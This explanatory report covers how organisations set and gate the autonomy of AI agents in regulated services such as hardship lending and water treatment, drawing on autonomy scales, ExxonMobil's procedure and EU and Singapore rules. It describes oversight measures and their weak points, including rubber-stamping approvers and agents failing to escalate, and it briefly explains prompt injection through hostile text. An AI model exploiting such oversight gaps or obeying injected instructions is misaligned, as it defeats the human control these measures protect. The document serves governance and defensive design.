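# When highly autonomous AI agents may operate in regulated services: permitted autonomy, approval and review

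## What it means to gate an AI agent's autonomy

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to plan and take actions, through tools or other systems, to reach a goal. For example, an agent with access to a bank's systems can look up a borrower's account, work out a new repayment schedule and enter it in the records, whereas a chatbot that explains the bank's policy on missed payments only produces text. Whoever runs such an agent must decide how much it may do before a person reviews its work. One approach is to set conditions, called gates, that the agent must meet before it may act with little human involvement. These conditions tighten or relax as the agent's autonomy changes.

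Computer scientists have never agreed on a single definition of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed eleven regulatory and industry frameworks and found that legal definitions consistently confuse what a model can do with how developers build the system around it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the most useful distinction for gating, which is that the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. The agent's actions can therefore surprise the person who set the goal, and a list of approved steps is unlikely to cover them all.

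A regulated setting is a service where the law decides who may provide it and what providers owe the people they serve. Consumer lending in Australia is one example. A lender there needs a licence, and a borrower who cannot keep up repayments may give the lender a "hardship notice", in speech or in writing. The *FAQs* on credit from the regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), state that a lender with enough information must notify the borrower of its decision within 21 days. If it refuses to change the contract, it must give its reasons and tell the borrower how to complain to an outside body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. Agents for this work are already on sale. Gradient Labs' *Hardship assessment and forbearance* advertises one that gathers the borrower's circumstances, runs the back-office review and resolves the case against the lender's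 own policies.

### Autonomy, capability and scope of action

Suppose an Australian lender uses an agent of this sort to handle its hardship notices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. The agent's capability is what it is technically able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. Its scope of action is the data it can read and the systems it can change. Feng and colleagues call roughly this "agency", as do Safin and Balta (2026) in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a paper on regulated settings from a Bavarian state research institute.

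An agent can be high on one of these and low on another. Feng and colleagues describe an agent with narrow scope but high autonomy, whose only tool is a calculator but which runs continuously in the background, unsupervised. Safin and Balta give a public-sector example, an agent that scans new legislation, writes briefings and posts them to an internal dashboard, but cannot alter any official record. They also describe the opposite case, a "supertool" that can update a database or send a formal notice, but only when a human operator triggers that step. Capability is also distinct from autonomy. A model with the highest benchmark scores has low autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, and a mediocre model can run alone on a simple, well-defined job.

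It is less clear how separate these properties stay in practice. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something developers can choose without changing an agent's capability or environment. Safin and Balta accept the distinction but argue that autonomy and scope constrain each other in regulated work. When an agent does more alone, they argue, a person has fewer chances to correct it, so its scope has to be narrower. They sketch this relationship qualitatively, without assuming a formal one, but their reasoning seems sound.

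Capability also affects attempts to measure autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. Evaluators then add human involvement round by round until the agent passes an accuracy threshold, and assign a level based on the help it needed. This seems to measure how much autonomy the agent can sustain, which depends at least as much on its capability as on its design. The lender can always choose a lower level than the agent could sustain, but if it chooses a higher one, its borrowers bear the risk.

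Reversibility is a property of the action itself: how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo it. Safin and Balta insist on this point because people are tempted to treat approval as a substitute for reversibility. A refusal letter that has reached the borrower is much harder to take back than a pending note on a loan file, even if an officer signed the letter.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role at each level. Their "user" is whoever issues the initial request, which in the lending case could well be the borrower. Oversight depends on the role of the lender's own staff, so the table below replaces the user with a hardship officer.

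| Level and user's role | What the agent does with a hardship notice | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Summarises the file or drafts a letter on request | Plans the case and makes every decision |
| L2, collaborator | Drafts a plan, then checks income and expenses while the officer phones the borrower | Edits the plan, shares out the work, takes over any part at will |
| L3, consultant | Plans and runs the case, pausing to ask what kind of relief would suit this borrower | Gives direction and requests changes, without editing the work directly |
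| L4, approver | Settles on a three-month deferral, prepares the contract change and stops before it takes effect | Approves or rejects, and supplies anything the agent lacks, such as a password |
| L5, observer | Decides, changes the contract and notifies the borrower | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The consultant (L3) and approver (L4) levels are easy to confuse because the agent pauses for a person in both. At L3 the agent asks an open question and uses the answer in its work, while at L4 it has already chosen an action and asks the person to approve or reject it. Feng and colleagues think L4 suits large volumes of low-stakes decisions, but they warn that its main hazard is disengaged approvers who start to accept requests without reviewing them. They also doubt that an agent can reliably identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

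Writers define L5 differently. In the original scheme, the human observer has no control except an emergency off-switch that halts all the agent's activity. In Safin and Balta's adaptation, the human "monitors and can intervene". A lender whose officers could take back one case while the agent continued working on the rest would be at L5 only under the second definition. Anyone who writes "L5" into a policy should specify which definition applies.

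A hardship desk handles both routine requests and cases in which someone could lose their home, so one autonomy level for the whole agent fits badly. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends setting autonomy for each class of task. In its example, a software team lets its agent install routine updates to third-party code alone, but any change to the login system needs a human-approved plan, then step-by-step review. The lender could likewise run its agent at L5 for one-month deferrals and at L4 for refusals.

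Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described an early scale of this kind in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Their scale has ten steps for dividing work between the operator and the computer. At the bottom, the human does the whole job. In the middle, the computer picks an action and waits for approval. Further up, it acts and reports afterwards, and at the top it decides whether to tell the human anything.

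The best-known scale today is for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), first issued in 2014 by the engineering standards body SAE, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Two of its rules carry over well to AI agents. First, the level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, since one car may have several features at different levels. Second, the system's design determines a person's role, whatever that person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver. Similarly, an officer who approves every case unread is still formally the approver, so the level alone is no evidence that anyone is checking.

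Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE scale to AI agents in general. Most of their grades describe what a system "can" do with a given amount of oversight, which mixes capability into autonomy. Feng and colleagues' levels are easier to use in a permission rule, because an inspector can see from the workflow what the officer has to do.

### Where a gate can sit

The permitted autonomy level is the highest level at which an agent may run for a given task and setting. The operator or a regulator chooses it, based largely on what is at stake in the task, and Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify it. Gates control when the agent may enter service, move up a level or take a particular action.

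An agent enters service when someone switches it on at a given level of autonomy for live cases. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for agents that gain independence skill by skill, starts every agent in an observe-only state. The agent leaves that state only after a set number of sessions and with a human's explicit authorisation. The lender's agent might spend its first weeks reading incoming notices and recording what it would decide, while officers decide the cases.

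For each later promotion to a higher level of autonomy, *The Digital Apprentice* requires evidence of competence at the skill and a recorded human authorisation. The agent cannot promote itself. If quality falls, the system moves the skill back down automatically, without anyone's consent. *Soei* (2026) proposes similar levels for coding agents and specifies the evidence required for each. An agent may hand back edits without step-by-step approval only if it has verified, or openly flagged, every claim it makes about its work. It may release software unattended only with a signed record of where each piece came from, a log that others can replay, and automatic revocation if results get worse.

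Within an autonomy level, gates can apply to single actions. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), asks organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to define significant checkpoints at which a human must approve. The lender could let its agent change repayment dates freely and still require a signature on every refusal. Safin and Balta observe that adding a checkpoint moves the agent towards L4 at that step, and removing it moves the agent towards L5.

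The practice of gating an AI agent's autonomy has no single name. *The Digital Apprentice* and *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* both use "graduated autonomy". *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) uses "earned authority", *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) uses "calibrated" and "adaptive" autonomy, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the term in its title. "Autonomy-calibrated activation" is not an established legal or technical term, so a reader who finds it in a contract should ask which gates it refers to.

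The names differ slightly in meaning. "Earned" autonomy points to a track record, while "adaptive" autonomy can change from one case to the next with the agent's uncertainty. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* compares the agent to a new employee, who starts with supervised, limited or reversible duties and gets wider ones after sustained evidence of good judgment. The comparison is imperfect because an agent, unlike an employee, may behave quite differently overnight if its model is upgraded. *Soei* gives a model upgrade as an example of what should trigger a demotion. Evidence of past performance can also mislead, so *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* sets a fixed limit on the autonomy an agent can earn, to bound what it could do if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

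### Approval, review and escalation

Prior approval means that a person must consent before an action takes effect. The lender's agent drafts a refusal letter, with reasons and complaint details, but an officer must approve the letter before it is sent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this kind of review a backstop, and credits it with allowing coding assistants to spread widely despite their imperfect reliability. Review takes up the officer's time, and each day a draft waits for it counts toward the 21 days that the law allows.

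In retrospective review, a person checks the action after it has taken effect. The agent grants a one-month deferral immediately, and an officer reviews it the following week, either because officers review every such case or because it is part of a sample. This suits actions that the lender can undo without serious loss. The term "post-execution review" can be confusing, because *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for an arrangement in which a person may inspect the agent's results before the agent commits them. If the borrower's contract has not yet changed at that point, the officer is still giving prior approval.

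Escalation means that the agent stops and passes the case to a person, for example because a borrower's email mentions violence at home or a payslip contradicts a bank statement. Safin and Balta distinguish this from a checkpoint, which halts the work at a fixed step however good the output looks, whereas escalation depends on the agent's own judgment that it should not go on. This is a weakness, because an agent that has misread a case may well not notice that it should stop. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* puts the trigger in a separate layer of explicit rules, which sends a case to a human whenever the language model's uncertainty is high, even if the case would normally count as low-risk. The agent then no longer decides when to stop, but this approach still fails if the model is confidently wrong.

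### The two errors a gate can make

A gate can fail by letting an unsafe agent act or by holding back an agent that would have helped. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that applying one standard to very different agents creates "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps". If the lender opens the gate too early, its agent may turn down hundreds of eligible borrowers before anyone reads a sample of the letters. Opening it too late leaves notices waiting for an officer when the agent could have answered them in minutes. Feng and colleagues allow that human involvement may make the result worse where the information is too complex for the user to follow, although they think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

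Mistakenly withholding permission from an agent is harder to detect than mistakenly granting it. A wrong decision by the agent leaves a record and probably a complaint, while a right decision it wasn't permitted to make leaves no trace unless someone logged what it would have done. The existing human process isn't necessarily safe either. In 2025 Australia's Federal Court ordered National Australia Bank and a subsidiary to pay A$15.5 million for failing, between 2018 and 2023, to answer 345 hardship applications within the required 21 days. According to ASIC's *NAB and AFSH penalised $15.5 million for failing customers facing financial hardship*, staff had wrongly used a "reject" button in the bank's system, so the customers received no response. An agent permitted to answer routine notices might have prevented the failure, or it might have used the same button and repeated the mistake many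 more times.

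## How to set the highest level of autonomy an agent may have

An organisation that knows what its agent can do still has to decide how much of that to allow. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the oil company ExxonMobil makes this decision and describes two working systems to which the company has applied its method. The paper compares the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval first.

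### Rate the capability, then lower the level

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability from C1 to C5, considering only what it can technically do. This rating caps the agent's autonomy, which runs from A1 to A5, so an agent rated C3 can have no more than A3. The reviewers then decide whether the risk of running the agent at that level is acceptable. ExxonMobil assesses this risk with the questionnaires and trained advisers it already had for other AI projects. If the risk is too high, the reviewers lower the level and assess it again. Few applications should still be too risky at A1, where a person starts every task, but any that are must be redesigned before the company deploys them.

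| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what the agent may do | Human's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called, such as labels for an image | Carry out one bounded task each time a person calls it | "Hands on" |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with a decision, such as a market forecast | Give advice, while people take every action | "Instructions on" |
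| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person defines | Carry out multi-step work under supervision | "Eyes on" |
| 4 | Work out for itself which tasks a goal requires, and complete them | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving single steps | "Mind on" |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | Make and carry out decisions under policies that people set beforehand | "Mind off" |

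Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to run at A1 to A3, but their A3 is very broad. An agent qualifies if a person approves its actions, if its actions are reversible, or if some other safeguard limits the damage. A3 could therefore include both an agent that waits for approval and one that acts first and relies on someone to undo its mistakes. A policy that permits A3 should specify which of these safeguards applies to which actions.

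The ceiling is the least convincing part of the procedure because a capability rating describes the most ambitious work an agent can attempt, not how often it succeeds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the autonomy people grant a system from how reliably the system uses it, and points out that a system with broad permissions may perform poorly on long tasks. The ceiling does stop an organisation from giving an agent work that is plainly beyond it, but nearly everything else in the procedure depends on the question about risk.

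### Two systems that run below their ceiling

ExxonMobil's data-repair system finds and fills gaps in sensor data from drilling sites. A supervising agent takes a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and divides it among specialised agents, which locate the gap, read the logs to find its cause and start a job to restore the missing data. Each specialised agent would rate C3 alone, but the company rates the whole system C4 because together the agents break a goal into tasks and combine the results. If reviewers had rated only the individual agents, they would have assessed the risk of a less capable system than the one in use.

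The company runs this system at A3, one level below its ceiling. A person monitors the results and approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised data-restoring job can corrupt systems that depend on the data or lower the data's quality without anyone noticing. Zheng and colleagues justify a level as high as A3 by arguing that people can check the system's output against a reliable reference, that each specialised agent reasons for only three or four steps, and that the repairs are reversible. Repairs are reversible only if someone notices a bad one before other systems have used the data, so the ability to check the output seems to matter most. The paper also considers A2 reasonable for this system, with the agents recommending repairs and people carrying them out.

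The other system advises engineers at oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 written field reports a year. It searches databases and operating procedures, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It rates C3 because it sends each question to the right specialist along an established route, without planning its own steps toward a larger goal. ExxonMobil runs it at A2, as an adviser only. The system's conclusions often depend on an engineer's unwritten knowledge of the field, so there is no independent reference to check them against. Nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

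Accountability also influenced both decisions. ExxonMobil's rule is that an agent should not run at a higher level of autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for. The company was not willing to answer for unsupervised changes to a data platform that its production depends on. At the oilfield, an engineer makes and answers for each decision, and has a chance to catch a flawed recommendation.

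These cases show that the procedure can set different levels for different reasons. They are weaker evidence that the levels were right, because the paper explains how the company chose each one but doesn't report how often either system went wrong afterwards.

### Why a read-only agent may run alone

The oilfield adviser reads a great deal and changes nothing, which suggests that a reviewer could reduce risk by limiting what an agent can touch as well as how independently it acts. Safin and Balta put both on a grid. One axis has the five autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues. The other has five levels of scope of action:

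1. The agent works only with material that someone gives it.
2. It uses local tools, such as a form checker, with no access to outside systems.
3. It reads outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It makes changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments, final submissions and updates to official records.

Safin and Balta mark four example positions on the grid. In the "Baseline", which is low on both axes, a person pastes in a document and copies out a summary. This is safe but saves little work. The "Supertool", described earlier, has wide scope and low autonomy. The "Autonomous Monitor" has high autonomy but can only read, like the legislation scanner in the previous section. The "Transformative Agent" is high on both axes. It might file an entire procurement case and write to official records at every step,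 while a person watches without signing anything. They consider this the most valuable position and the hardest to reach in practice.

People have few chances to correct an agent that acts alone, so its errors must be ones they can tolerate. If the legislation scanner misreads a clause, it puts a wrong sentence on a dashboard, and nothing further happens until a person reads it and acts. An agent that makes the same error when writing to an official register may change somebody's legal position at once, and other offices may rely on the entry before anyone checks it.

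An agent with read-only access to personal files may still leak them if it can send data to outside services. Letting it run alone is therefore justified only if there are also limits on where it can send what it reads.

The grid adds a second option to ExxonMobil's procedure. When the risk is too high, reviewers can narrow the agent's scope and reassess the risk before they lower its autonomy. Safin and Balta describe two ways to do this. "Tool fencing" builds a restriction into the tool, which might reject anything the model tries to write in a field reserved for people. "Write staging" has the agent write to a provisional record that becomes official only after a separate step, which turns a level 5 action into a level 4 one. Reviewers have to judge how much autonomy a given reduction in scope justifies.

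### The factors that decide the level

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has the most detailed official list of factors. It separates factors that make an error worse from those that make one more likely. The table below combines its list with the reasons ExxonMobil gave.

| Factor | How to assess it | What points to a lower level |
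|---|---|---|
| Severity | Describe the worst plausible error and who would bear it | Injury, loss of a home or income, or failure of an essential service |
| Reversibility | For each action, have someone carry out the reversal and record its time and cost | The action creates a contract, moves money or changes something physical |
| Checkability | Find a source other than the agent that would reveal an error, and time the check | Only an expert's judgment could reveal it, or only the eventual harm |
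| Scope of action | List every tool and what its credentials allow, whatever the instructions say | The agent can write to official records or control a whole computer |
| Exposure to hostile inputs | Trace how text from outsiders could reach the agent and then influence an action | The agent reads the open web or incoming email and can also act |
| The organisation's readiness | Name who would answer for a mistake, who supervises and who can stop the agent | Nobody has the time, the skill or the authority |

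The cost of delay belongs on the list too, and can favour either more autonomy or less.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes scoring the severity of harm from 1 to 10, with the manager of the business line setting the score and the chief risk officer countersigning it. The second signature seems sensible, because the manager may well want the agent running. But the scale's example of a 10 is an agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation. This makes the agent's autonomy part of the measure of harm, so a reviewer who used the score to choose the autonomy level would be reasoning in a circle. It is better to score the harm as if nobody would intervene, and then decide who should intervene.

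Hostile inputs matter because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent then follows, which is called prompt injection. IMDA contrasts an agent that reads only a knowledge base kept by trusted staff with one that browses the web. It recommends "taint tracing", or mapping every route that untrusted data could take through the system. It also prefers software-enforced limits to limits that exist only in the agent's instructions.

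Reviewers then have to combine the factors. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos did this separately for each type of internal IT request, scoring it on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were rated low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

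Averaging the scores would be dangerous, because several harmless features could hide a serious one. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score agents from 1 to 3 on twelve factors and put any agent with a single 3 in the highest risk tier. In their example, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is in the top tier because it handles regulated data. They acknowledge that this may seem too restrictive, but argue that no number of low-risk features should offset a high-risk one. Their argument is persuasive for severe and irreversible harm, but less so for some of their other factors, since long-term memory alone puts an otherwise harmless agent in the top tier. Their method also takes the autonomy level as an input, so it is better suited to choosing safeguards for a given level than to choosing the level.

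### An example: pumps and chlorine

Suppose a water utility builds an agent to maintain its pumps. The agent reads vibration and usage data, works out which pump is likely to fail and why, checks for spare parts and drafts a maintenance order. It plans its own steps towards a goal, so the reviewers rate the whole system C4. They start by considering autonomy level A4, at which the agent would issue orders without anyone's approval.

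Most errors at this task would be tolerable. An unnecessary order wastes a crew's time and some parts. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, describes a similar AI system that predicts generator failures. It identifies the risk that staff will replace equipment too early. A technician can check the agent's diagnosis by examining the pump, and a planner can cancel an order any time before the crew starts work. The agent doesn't need access to the plant's control network, because the utility can send the data out to it, as CISA advises. A contractor's report might contain hostile text, but the agent can write only to the work-order system.

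The worst order the agent could plausibly file would shut down a pump while its backup was under repair, which is enough to rule out A4. At A3, the agent files routine inspection orders itself, but a planner must release any order that takes equipment out of service. The utility already employs planners who do this work, so the reviewers accept the risk and set the level at A3.

The utility then asks the same agent to change the chlorine dose in the drinking water. The agent still rates C4, so the reviewers start at A4 again, but most of their other answers change. Too little chlorine can let dangerous microbes reach customers, and too much can also make the water unsafe. An operator can reset the dose in seconds but cannot recall water that has left the plant. An instrument downstream measures the chlorine only after the dose has taken effect, and if the instrument is faulty, an agent that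 relies on it will repeat the error. The agent would also need to write to the control network, so a hostile instruction in a contractor's report could reach the dosing equipment.

These answers rule out A4. One could argue for A3 if an operator approves every change, since CISA advises utilities to limit AI control of equipment "without a human in the loop" and approval would put a human in the loop. But CISA also warns in the same guidance that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, and it defines safety to include systems that deliver chemical agents. An operator who approves a dose without working it out has in effect left the decision to the agent. Approval also leaves the route into the control network open.

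The reviewers therefore lower the level to A2. The agent recommends a dose using exported data, and an operator checks it against a separate reading before entering it by hand. If nobody on the night shift could recognise a bad recommendation, A2 would be too high for that shift. The reviewers would then consider A1, where an operator asks the agent for a single bounded calculation. If even that seemed likely to mislead people, the utility should not use the agent for dosing until someone has redesigned the agent.

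This example also shows that the capability ceiling makes sense only for systems whose behaviour engineers cannot specify in advance. Many water plants already adjust chlorine with a simple automatic controller. Such a device would probably be rated C1 on ExxonMobil's scale, with a ceiling of A1, yet it runs all day without anyone approving its adjustments. Engineers accept this because the controller is predictable and they can test it across its whole range. CISA even recommends traditional automation as one fallback when an AI-enabled process fails.

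### Whether two reviewers would choose the same level

Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, but they leave testing whether ExxonMobil's reviewers do so to future work. Studies of similar scales have had mixed results.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) had three researchers score ten agent applications by reading their code. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Overall kappa was 0.64, which is fairly good. It was 0.65 for how the application keeps a human involved but only 0.30 for what actions the application can take, partly because developers can add their own tools, which makes an application's full reach hard to see. The low agreement on actions is a concern for any method that depends on scope of action, as Safin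 and Balta's does.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two coders used a five-level scale to rate how much each of 20 people had delegated to an AI system. They chose the same level half the time and never differed by more than one level. That may be good enough for research, but on ExxonMobil's scale a difference of one level can decide whether anyone supervises the agent's steps. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) reports much higher agreement between two researchers, with a kappa of 0.94. But the researchers were classifying software developers' survey answers about how much autonomy the developers would accept, which is probably easier than inspecting a system whose documentation is incomplete.

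Even people who write a scale can apply it inconsistently. Liu and colleagues score "action authority" from 1, for agents that only read or advise, to 3, for agents with full authority to execute transactions. In their worked example, they give a 1 to a type of agent that carries out purchases and payments. A 3 would have moved this agent from the medium tier to the highest.

Other disagreements are about the facts of a particular setting. Safin and Balta treat one agent's emails as reversible because they go to departments whose staff would notice a misdirected document. IMDA uses emails to outside parties as its example of an action that is hard to reverse. Both judgments are reasonable, but a form that recorded only whether the agent sends email would not distinguish the two cases.

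As a precaution, two people can rate each system separately and write down their reasons. If they disagree, the organisation can start at the lower of the two levels while it finds out why. If it separates capability from permission, as ExxonMobil does, it can raise the permitted level later without repeating the capability assessment.

### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

A procedure that includes level A5 assumes that some agents could qualify for it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should never build the most autonomous agents. They reviewed agent products and research, and assessed how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy, accuracy and efficiency. They found that it can bring both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, but that risks to privacy,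 safety and security grow as people give up control. They saw "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms in full autonomy, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that people still partly control.

They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good argument for an independent check before an irreversible act. ExxonMobil's procedure would also require one, because an action this severe and hard to undo could not pass its risk question at a high level of autonomy.

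How much Mitchell and colleagues would forbid depends on which of their definitions is used. Their text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent at A5 might not meet that definition, because it still works within policies and boundaries that people authorised. Their table of agent levels leaves out the constraints and describes the top level as a model that creates and executes new code. This would include agents that ExxonMobil rates only C3, which can write and run code to analyse a dataset while a person supervises. Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy and capability is useful here, because the ability to write code is a capability, and an organisation can still require approval before the code runs.

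The claim that risk rises with autonomy also needs qualifying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that autonomy can reduce the opportunities for human review, but argues that its effect on safety depends on which actions the agent can take and how much harm an error would do. A legislation scanner that runs unattended is surely less dangerous than a payment agent whose human approver has stopped reading the requests. This doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, who compare a system with a more autonomous version of itself, but it makes autonomy alone a poor basis for a ban.

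In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could challenge unfair charges and give ordinary users help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers and personal assistants. They add that developers can restrict an agent to tasks its user is entitled to perform. Most of these benefits are still unrealized, and many would remain possible under a rule that kept a person in control of consequential steps.

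Mitchell and colleagues' argument is strongest when an agent can write new code and also has wide access. For the other kinds of agent in their table, developers decide which functions exist, so a reviewer can list what the agent might do. An agent that writes its own code can create functions that the reviewer could not have listed. The reviewer then has to judge its scope by the limits placed on it, such as which networks it can reach and which credentials it holds. If the organisation cannot enforce those limits from outside the agent, it does not know what the agent can do and has no sound basis for granting A4 or A5.

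## What AI laws and official guidance require before an agent acts alone

Most legal duties do not depend on an agent's level of autonomy, so an organisation can choose that level carefully and still break the law. The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act depend on what a system is for. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) depends on whether a person really takes part in a decision and how seriously it affects someone. Singapore's guidance comes closest to regulating autonomy itself, but it is voluntary. None of the three sets a maximum level of autonomy or requires a person to approve every action an agent takes.

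| Instrument | What triggers its duties | Who must approve | Human involvement it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding) | An intended use that the Act treats as high-risk | Usually only the provider, which assesses its own system before selling it | People who can understand, override and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 (binding) | A decision with serious effects in which no person has a real say | Nobody, if a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent justifies the decision | Either a real human decision beforehand or, in most cases, human review on request |
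| Singapore's framework for agents (voluntary) | The risk of the task, including the agent's autonomy | The organisation's own staff, at checkpoints it defines | Approval of high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |

### How a use becomes high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the ordinary rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, although the Commission calls its thinking preliminary. Autonomy matters mainly for the underlying model, because the Commission can designate a model as a "systemic risk" based on its autonomy and use of tools. This designation gives the model's developer extra duties.

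Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires to be independently assessed. Or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers specific uses in eight areas, including judging whether a person is creditworthy, deciding who is eligible for public benefits and prioritising emergency calls.

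The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A lender therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by moving its agent from L5, where an officer only observes, to L4, where an officer approves each decision.

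As the earlier examples show, whether Annex III covers an agent depends heavily on the agent's exact purpose. An agent that decided new loan applications for a European lender would clearly be judging creditworthiness. It is less clear that an agent does so when it weighs a borrower's income and expenses before offering a deferral, but a cautious lender would assume that it does. Annex III also covers safety components in the water supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed that term to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excluded those meant solely for efficiency or automation. The new definition would probably exclude the agent that schedules pump maintenance but include the one that sets the chlorine dose, since chlorine's main purpose is to make the water safe.

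The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, defines the intended purpose in its instructions, contracts and advertising. Makers of general-purpose agents could use this to avoid the high-risk rules, because their agents can do many listed tasks without being built for any of them. The European Commission tries to prevent this. If a provider presents its agent as suitable for almost anything, the agent counts as high-risk unless all the provider's materials, and not just a line in the terms of service, consistently exclude high-risk uses.

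A lender that buys an agent restricted from high-risk use and uses it for credit decisions anyway may legally become its provider, with much heavier duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that the system should not be adapted for high-risk use. If it had, the lender could have to prove that the system is safe without being able to see how it works.

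These guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even in their final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

A provider may exempt a system from the high-risk rules, even for a use listed in Annex III, if the system does one of four limited tasks. The Commission interprets all four narrowly. The table gives examples based on the Commission's draft.

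| Exempt job | Likely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders, or flagging incomplete forms | Labelling documents as more or less useful to the official |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting departures from past decisions | Comparing completed benefit decisions for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
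| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the law and internal guidance that an official will need | Recommending how to decide the case |

The distinction between preparing a decision and recommending one affects agents most. An agent that lists the relevant laws leaves the official to analyse the case, whereas an agent that recommends a decision has already done that analysis. Human involvement can help a provider show that a task is preparatory, but adding an approval step is not enough by itself to qualify for the exemption.

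Few agents that carry a case from start to finish could qualify for an exemption, because the European Commission treats linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, and names agentic systems as an example. A lender could not split its agent into one program that reads payslips, another that calculates disposable income and a third that drafts the decision, then claim an exemption for the first two. ExxonMobil rated its group of data-repair agents as a whole for the same reason.

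The exemption also doesn't apply if the system profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things like their finances, health or reliability. Most lending decisions involve such profiling. An agent that only sorts incoming hardship notices by date and checks for missing pages might still qualify.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, with no separate test of whether the system is dangerous in practice. This makes the rule easier to apply, but a provider has an obvious interest in calling its system preparatory.

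### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

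Oversight measures for a high-risk system must be proportionate to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, but autonomy does not affect whether the system is high-risk.

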